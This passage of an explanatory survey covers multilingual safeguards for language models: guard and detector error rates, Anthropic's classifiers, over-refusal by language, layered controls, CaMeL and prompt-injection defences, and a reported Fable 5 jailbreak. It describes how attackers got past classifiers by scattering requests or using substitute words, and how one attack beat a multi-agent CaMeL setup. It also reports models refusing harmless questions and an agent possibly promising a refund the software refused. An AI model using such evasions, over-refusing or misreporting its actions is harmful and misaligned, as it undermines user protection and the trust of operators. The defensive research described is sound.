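| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
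| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard covers 17 languages, including all of these. In Arabic, it flagged more harmless statements than in any other language and missed more hateful ones than in any language except Hindi.

A different threshold couldn't fix this. Given one hateful and one harmless statement picked at random, Qwen3Guard scored the hateful one higher 84% of the time in English, and PolyGuard 87%. In Latin-script Hindi, both did so only 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%, while native speakers had a comparable accuracy of 92%. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 65% to 81% on average in nine languages, but only from 55% to 59% in Arabic, and not at all in Hindi.

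These guards were tested on hate speech but built to judge requests to a chatbot, so their absolute error rates may not carry over to jailbreaks. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, as all three are founders of or advisers to a company that builds detectors of harmful behaviour, the approach the paper favours. Still, the choice of task does not easily explain both guards' poor results in Arabic and Hindi, since the task was the same in every language.

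These gaps are also too large to be due to chance, though some gaps in tables like this one could be. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. Detecting a language that really is 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per language.

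*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards for AI agents and found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much outside English, while the guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Testing only in English reveals neither problem. Models built specifically as agent guards were the most sensitive to language. The paper argues that translation hurts a guard more when it has to compare the user's instructions with the other text it is given than when it only reads the request. Nobody on the team could read the Swahili or Amharic prompts, so those results depend on judge models and translation back into English.

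### Guards in ten African languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guards on problems that matter locally. They started from questions by doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists in six African countries. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a chatbot to follow in that setting. Other models then wrote two conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke at least one of them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten languages.

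The table shows F1 scores for some of the 15 models in the study. The third column mixes English rules with an African-language conversation, and in the last both are in the African language:

| Model | All English | English rules only | All African-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
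| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first three are multilingual guards with fixed categories of harm. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are guards that read the operator's rules, and DeepSeek 3.1 is a general-purpose model.

PolyGuard is the only one of the six that didn't get worse outside English, and Abdullahi and colleagues describe it as comparatively robust. But its steady score is very weak evidence of how well it understands Yoruba. If about half of the conversations break a rule, a guard that flagged every conversation would score 67, and PolyGuard scored below that in all three conditions. It applies its own categories, so it can pass a conversation that breaks a local rule, such as one about medical advice.

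The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are more informative, because both versions did very well in English. The larger one dropped to 52.0 when the rules were also in the African language, but scored 81.5 when the rules stayed in English. Eleven of the 15 models did better with English rules. An operator serving Hausa speakers should probably keep the guard's rules in English until a test shows otherwise.

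Poor translation may cause part of these drops. An automatic scorer gave the Igbo rules an average of 43 out of 100 and the Tumbuka rules zero. The team dropped Tumbuka and, in the other languages, every item that scored 70 or less, which left only 98 test conversations in Igbo. One native speaker in each of four languages checked 20 items to set that cutoff, and nobody checked the other six languages.

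### Similarity to known attacks

A similarity detector turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of known attacks. A multilingual embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. A detector that stores only English attacks might therefore catch the same attacks in Russian, without retraining or translation.

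Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested this with a fixed list of 13,811 unsafe English prompts, which they call a codebook. The score of a new prompt x is its similarity to the closest entry:

s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all entries c in the codebook

Here f(x) is the embedding of the prompt, and the detector flags it if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers translated four test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. These are the shares of unsafe prompts that the detector caught while flagging no more than 1% of harmless ones, using Google's translations:

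| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injection prompts from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| 2. Other standard injection prompts | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| 3. JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 4. Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The detector transferred well between languages on the second set, where the attacks follow familiar templates. It caught almost nothing on the fourth set, and did slightly worse in English than in translation. It failed there because the requests were unfamiliar, and it would have failed even if every prompt had been in English. An attacker therefore gains much more from finding a new framing than from translating an old one. The study included no low-resource languages, for which embeddings may be less reliable.

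Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on the first set by 96%, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that catches about a quarter of the attacks. A looser threshold, reported in another of their tables, probably explains the difference. At that threshold, the full codebook caught 98% of the English attacks in that set but flagged 80% of the harmless prompts, along with 29% to 55% of the translated harmless ones. A filter set that way would stop most attacks, but it would block so many harmless prompts that the chatbot would be unusable.

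In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained their detector instead of using a ready-made embedding. They translated English prompts into other languages, translated them back, and kept the versions that preserved the meaning and purpose. This gave them 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks in 11 languages. Their contrastive training moves jailbreaks with the same intent closer together, whatever the language, and pushes harmless prompts away from them. It also gives extra weight to jailbreaks in languages with few examples.

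The detector reached an F1 of 98.5%, and 97.1% on languages absent from its training data. Jiang and colleagues say that the multilingual examples all derive from English prompts. The figures therefore show that the detector recognizes translated English jailbreaks, including in new languages. They don't show whether it would recognize a new framing invented by a Thai speaker, and the codebook results are a reason to doubt that it would.

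### Reading activations, and Anthropic's classifiers

A detector can also use the protected model's activations instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation.

Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe still works in another language, but less well. Some persuasive framings could weaken it more, because they make a harmful request register as harmless. A probe also works only on the model its developers trained it for, and a business that rents a model from another company usually can't see the activations.

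Anthropic has combined probes with guard models. For the first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers wrote a "constitution" describing which content is harmful and which is allowed. They used it to generate artificial training examples for two classifiers, one that checked prompts and another that checked answers as the model wrote them. The system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23% more computation.

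*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around such classifiers. Some scattered a request through harmless-looking text. Others had the model answer in harmless substitute words, which a classifier that saw only the answer could not interpret. These attacks also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another.

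The new system checks each answer together with its prompt, in two stages. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every exchange, averaging its score over recent tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it. If the score is high, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −3 and the threshold is 0, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the exchange goes through. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads only to a second check. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

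| System | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and convincing. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but less of that drop is due to the new design than it seems, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

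The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. At the old system's rate, they would have been expected to find about four, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They found no attack that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found such attacks on the earlier two-classifier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

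The main comparison pools all languages, and a pooled refusal rate can hide a serious problem in one of them. Suppose 0.1% of the traffic is in Hausa and the system wrongly refuses 5% of it. This would add only 0.005 percentage points to the total, a tenth of the reported 0.05%. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their low refusal rate doesn't mean that a filter for fraud or harassment could match it.

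### Translating into English first

If detectors work best in English, an operator can translate every prompt into English before checking it. Alanova and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues' finding that translating text before classifying it detects toxicity better than multilingual classifiers do, especially in low-resource languages. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, translating Igbo requests also led commercial agents to fetch fewer harmful pages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* proposes translation for agent guards but doesn't test it.

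The detector then depends on the translator. If the translator turns a harmful question into an innocent one, any filter that reads the translation will miss it. Mixed languages and unusual spellings make such errors more likely, and a local threat or insult may have no English equivalent. If the translator is a language model, it can also follow an instruction in the text instead of translating it. Even a good translation doesn't help against deceptive framing, because it preserves the false story along with the request.

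### A million prompts

Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile prompts and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 hostile prompts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

This detector would look excellent on most benchmarks, because benchmarks contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. In PolyGuardPrompts, 16.6% of the answers are unsafe. The multilingual HaloGuard missed 360 of those and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless answers, which works out at a recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6%. Three-quarters of its alarms on the benchmark were right. With the same error rates and 100 harmful answers in a million, it would raise about 61,000 false alarms, and only 0.15% of its alarms would be right. Its F1 would fall from 83% to about 0.3%. (Everyday conversation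 is probably easier to recognize as harmless than benchmark text, so the real figure should be better than this.)

The contrastive detector has the same problem. If its test set had the same mix as its full dataset and its precision equalled its recall, an F1 of 98.5% would mean a false positive rate of about 0.8%, nearly the rate in the example.

Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% means 500 alarms per million exchanges. Even if those alarms caught all 100 hostile exchanges, four in five would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Refusing 400 harmless questions in a million to stop a weapon is easy to defend, but suspending 400 people's accounts is harder.

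A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate in English may give a very different rate in another language. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged anything scoring above 0.5, and it gave harmless French statements a typical score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese ones 0.83. An operator who set the threshold on French text would badly underestimate how many Portuguese speakers it would block. Operators need to measure the rate separately in each language, and a business with only a few dozen labelled examples in Igbo can't measure a rate of 1%.

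### Who pays for over-refusal

Safety training also produces false alarms, in which a model refuses a harmless question or answers it less fully than it could. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how this loss of helpfulness varies by language. They compared four open models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed. Both versions of each model answered 300 harmless but alarming-looking questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program, in each of six languages. A judge model chose the more helpful answer. The paper's "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the version without refusals, with ties counted in part.

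Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that people who don't use English "consistently" face a larger penalty holds for only two of the four models. Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the penalty was 19.3 points higher than in English for Google's Gemma 3 and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. The difference was 0.6 points for Llama 3.3, and for Qwen3 the penalty was 10.3 points lower than in English.

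Of the 100 questions closest to the boundary, Gemma 3 refused 22 in English, 33 in Korean and 53 in Vietnamese. It also gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of harmful requests in Vietnamese, compared with 5.4% in English, so its Vietnamese users got slightly less protection and lost many more legitimate answers. On the easier questions it refused less often, and most of the loss in helpfulness came from answers with less practical detail.

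Two checks support the result for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the differences from English shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points but didn't disappear. On ordinary, harmless questions, they fell to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and about zero for Qwen2.5. Most of the difference therefore appears when a question looks dangerous.

Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's small loss of helpfulness outside English to safeguards that fail to activate in other languages. Their figures give this little support. Qwen3 answered 6.7% of harmful requests unsafely in English and an average of 7.0% in the other five languages. Only Korean was clearly worse, at 10.2%. Qwen3 may be better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones in those languages, or its answers may lose less detail.

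Sabadin and colleagues warn that raising a detector's threshold in one language to reduce false alarms also removes protection from that language's speakers, while lowering it to catch more harm silences more of them. They recommend asking vendors for the rates of false alarms and missed harm in every language, and sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language instead of blocking them automatically. If a detector can barely separate harmful from harmless text, as with Latin-script Hindi, adjusting the threshold only changes which error users face more often.

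## Combining several controls

No known safeguard stops every attack, so operators use layered controls, which are several safeguards of different kinds arranged so that one failure does not cause harm. Security engineers also call this defence in depth.

Some safeguards make an attack less likely to succeed. Multilingual safety training does this, and so do guard models and other filters. Other safeguards limit the damage after an attack has succeeded:

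- Least privilege means giving a system only the data and powers that its task needs.
- Separation keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do.
- Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the software carries it out.
- Rate limits cap how often the system can act, or how much money it can pay out.
- Logging keeps a record, so that staff can spot an attack and sometimes reverse it.

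Safety training and filters depend on how well a model understands the text, so they tend to work less well in languages the model knows poorly. A limit of £50 per refund doesn't depend on that understanding, so it works equally well in Igbo and English.

### When layers fail together

Suppose an operator has three layers (safety training, a filter on prompts and a filter on answers) and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the probability that an attack gets past all three is 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%.

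Now suppose that each layer misses half of the attacks in a low-resource language. If the failures are still independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% get through. Each layer misses five times as many attacks as before, and the three together miss 125 times as many. But if all three layers fail on the same prompts, 50% get through, and two of the layers add no protection.

The general formula for layers A, B and C is

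P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

Multiplying the individual miss rates of the three controls gives the correct combined miss rate only if attacks that get past A are no more likely than other attacks to get past B and C.

Real systems probably fall in between, but even a partial overlap in what the layers miss makes the combination much less effective. Suppose that three layers all miss the same 40% of attacks because they can't understand them, and that each independently misses one in six of the rest. Each layer still misses half overall, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. Together, the three miss 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³, or 40.3%. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower this only to about 40.0%. A control that doesn't need to understand the language, and that stops nine in ten of the remaining attacks, would lower it to 4%.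 This is the main reason to choose different kinds of layers.

There is some reason to expect different controls to miss some of the same attacks. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, for example, both did little better than chance on hate speech in Latin-script Hindi, though they may have missed different prompts. To measure the overlap, an operator has to run every layer on the same prompts and count the ones that all of them miss. Operators can also create overlap by accident if their software translates a message once and passes the translation to every filter, because one bad translation can cause them all to miss an attack.

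The risk also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. With ten independent tries, an attacker succeeds at least once about 1% of the time if each try has a 0.1% chance, and 74% of the time if each has a 12.5% chance. Limiting a user to ten tries is therefore decent protection only where the other layers are strong. A limit on the total payout helps either way.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

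Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to protect agents against indirect prompt injection. It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her manager, and gives the manager's address. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

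1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter gives the calendar entries to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only process text. It stores the result as a variable. The privileged model can refer to this variable by name but never sees what is in it.
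4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

An attacker who hides an instruction in a calendar invitation may well fool the quarantined model, but can't add a step to the program because it already exists by then. An attacker might instead change the recipient's address in an untrusted document that the program reads. The labels then allow the policy to block the email, because the new recipient has no permission to read its contents.

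None of this requires anyone to recognize the attack, so the language of the hidden instruction should matter much less than it does for a filter. The instruction can't add a step to the program, whether it is in Japanese or English. The attacker can still corrupt the data, though. In the calendar example, the manager might receive a false schedule.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates tasks to others. They used five underlying models and left out the policies in step 5, so the experiment tested the fixed program alone. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL.

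They also built an attack that got through a system in which every agent had this protection. One agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, and the second agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The 0.2% therefore applies to the attacks in the benchmark, and someone who studies the design can succeed more often. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, which reduced the success rate to 0.0%.

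### What separation costs

Sources disagree about how much these designs reduce usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with "comparable task performance". Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version did reduce usefulness, but less as the underlying models became more capable, and they call the loss modest for the strongest models.

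*ATrust* (2026) is less favourable, reporting that defences with a fixed boundary between trusted and untrusted material often lose a lot of usefulness. Its own method lets the agent gradually take in outside information that the task needs. Across ten combinations of benchmark and model, attacks on agents using this method succeeded between 0.18% and 4.48% of the time, and in eight of the ten, usefulness scores were higher than with no defence. Some stricter defences let fewer attacks through but completed less of the work. The comparison calls for a bit of caution because it comes from the developers of a competing method.

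The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. If a user asks the assistant to email her schedule, her request contains everything needed for the plan. But if she asks it to do whatever her landlord's latest email requests, a model that isn't allowed to read the email can't plan the work.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make a similar point through ten case studies in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They expect an email assistant to lose little from planning in advance, as long as its plans can handle details such as an unknown number of recipients. A programming agent loses more, because in their safest design it sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

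Some researchers doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, and recommend building agents for particular jobs. To screen job applicants, for example, a separate model can read each CV and fill in fixed fields such as years of experience, and ordinary software can then rank the candidates. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV might still inflate their own score, but can't make the system reject everyone else.

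### Advice from the UK's cyber security agency

David C gives similar advice to developers in his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, and aligns his recommendations with a baseline standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI.

He recommends that designers first ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call, then constrain those actions with ordinary software instead of relying on keeping malicious text out. He also passes on a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. For example, a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have access to a company's payment system, because the company wouldn't give the stranger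 that access.

David C recommends making attacks harder, for example by marking which text is data. But he warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. For monitoring, he suggests logging tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it works.

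He fears that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection. Websites came to depend on databases before most had dealt with the problem, and a decade of break-ins followed.

### A refund request in Igbo

Suppose a furniture shop's customer-service agent works in many languages and can issue refunds. A customer writes in Igbo that a £900 sofa arrived ruined, that a manager has already approved a refund, and that he needs the money today to pay for a sick child's treatment. None of it is true, and the shop's thirty-day limit has passed.

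Safety training against harmful requests does little here, because developers don't train models to refuse refunds. Training a model to rank instructions by source could help if the system prompt states the thirty-day rule. But the model may apply that rule less reliably in Igbo. Commercial agents fetched pages for harmful requests much more often in Igbo than in English, though those tests didn't involve refunds.

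The filters probably let the message through as well, because it concerns furniture, mentions nothing dangerous and doesn't tell the model to ignore its rules. A stricter filter would mostly block honest customers whose sofas arrived damaged.

CaMeL doesn't solve this problem either, because it protects the user's request from other people's text, and here the user wrote the manipulative text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that fixing a plan in advance doesn't prevent injections in the user's own prompt. They suggest removing that prompt from the model's context once it is no longer needed. The shop could have one model convert the message into a form with an order number, a type of request and a reason chosen from a list. The software would then discard the message and decide from the form and the shop's own records.

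The form has no field for a sick child or an unnamed manager, so most of the pressure disappears before the decision. The false claim of damage remains, because "arrived damaged" is one of the reasons on the list. The model could also misread the Igbo and choose the wrong reason.

Least privilege addresses much of the remaining risk. Under Willison and Bista's rule, an agent reading a customer's message should have only that customer's privileges. Customers can request a refund but can't approve one, so the agent should only submit the refund form. Ordinary software then checks that the customer has signed in, that the order is theirs, that thirty days haven't passed and that nobody has already refunded it. The software pays refunds of up to £50 automatically and sends larger ones to an employee. A manager's approval counts only if the manager has recorded it in the shop's system.

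The refund request for the sofa fails the thirty-day check, so the system doesn't issue an automatic refund. If the customer appeals, an employee sees the delivery date, the order history and any photographs. Translating the customer's original message would expose the employee to the story about the child, and people fall for such stories too, so the employee should probably look at the records first. Logs might also show that the same account claimed damage on four other orders that year.

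The shop can still lose money. A customer who falsely says that a £40 lamp arrived broken within the last thirty days will get a refund, as he might at a shop counter. Suppose the shop receives 200 false claims in Igbo, for items worth £300 on average, and half of them succeed. Without a limit, it loses £30,000. With a £50 limit on automatic refunds, it loses at most £5,000 if employees reject the larger false claims. If the same claims were made in English and only a tenth succeeded, the shop would lose £6,000 without the limit and at most £1,000 with it. The limit cuts the loss by at least five-sixths in either language, even though the agent is much easier to fool in Igbo.

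The agent might also tell the customer that his refund is on its way even though the software has refused it. To prevent this, the shop can have the software write the confirmation itself, in Igbo that a native speaker has checked.

Honest customers whose problems don't fit the form will have to wait for an employee. If the model handles Igbo poorly and sends more Igbo messages for review, Igbo speakers will wait longer than English speakers for the same refund.

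### Approval fatigue, delay and expense

Human approval works only if the reviewer pays attention. Suppose the shop's agent sends 1,000 refunds a day for review, and five are fraudulent. At two minutes each, the reviews take 33 hours, more than four people's working days. An employee who approves 199 honest refunds for every fraudulent one will probably start approving refunds without reading them.

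Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers can become a safety risk. The interface matters too, since checking an email on a computer is much easier than listening to a voice assistant read it aloud. Even an attentive person can miss data hidden in invisible characters. An operator could require fewer approvals by exempting apparently safe actions, such as emails to coworkers, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use one of those emails to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

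It seems better to ask for a few approvals, only where a mistake would be expensive or irreversible, than to ask for many. The £50 limit, for example, lets some small frauds through so that employees have time to examine the large claims.

Other layers differ in how much delay and expense they add. A guard model or a quarantined model needs time and computing power to process the text, although Anthropic's use of a lightweight probe before a larger classifier shows that developers can greatly reduce the computation. Checking a date or a spending limit takes almost no time or computing power. A few seconds' delay doesn't matter for a request about a sofa, but a parent asking about swallowed tablets shouldn't have to wait for approval to see a poison centre's phone number.

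### Testing with native speakers

A shop that tests its agent only in English won't learn how the agent behaves in Igbo. Translating the English tests helps, but translation introduces errors, as it did in MultiJail.

For the refund agent, native speakers could write the messages themselves, the way customers would type them on a phone, including some that mix Igbo and English. Half could be honest claims and half false claims that use some kind of pressure. Testers would run each message through the whole system several times, then do the same with English versions. They could measure the main result by counting the refunds the system paid, without a judge model. The native speakers would still need to check the replies for false promises and for cases where the agent misunderstood or insulted honest customers.

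Small tests can be misleading. If the agent makes no mistakes on 40 independent false claims, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). To lower that upper limit to 1%, the testers need about 300 claims without a failure. Repeating one message ten times doesn't count as ten independent claims, because the same wording is likely to get the same result each time. The GSMA and Zindi tests include some cases in Igbo, but the shop would need to add cases about its own refund rules.

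Some testers should also know how the safeguards work and have time to revise their messages. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, adaptive attackers, who tailor their attacks to a defence they know, can still get past defences that rely on prompts or extra training.

Testing the whole system matters because researchers have published little evidence on complete sets of layers, especially outside English. Most studies measure one model, one detector or one defence. Multiplying their results together won't reliably show how a combination performs, because the failures may overlap. A combination can also have a weakness that none of its parts has alone, as the attack on several CaMeL agents showed.

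### Why the US government restricted Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a major commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

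On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without its permission. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the letter gave no details of the government's security concern, but that the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak.

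Later accounts support this. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reported that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. The technique apparently needed no foreign language or emotional pressure. Anthropic describes it as essentially a request to find and fix flaws in a piece of software, which a programmer doing honest security work would also make.

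Anthropic disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model, saying that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company was assessing its own product, but it is reasonable to ask how jailbreaks should be judged. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed scoring them on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can use them in an attack, and how easy they are to find. This jailbreak would score low on the first measure.

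Fable already had layered controls. Besides safety training, it had classifiers with what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning they deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that got slightly past them would often reach only such requests. Anthropic also monitored use of the model and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It says testers had found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but that someone probably would eventually.

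Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one technique and is little evidence of how well the safeguards handle others. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the software tells the user and reroutes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces the inconvenience of false alarms, but Opus 4.8 was among the models that could reproduce the demonstration, so rerouting a request wouldn't necessarily prevent the same result.

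The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key to this was easing officials' concerns about people getting around the safeguards. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.
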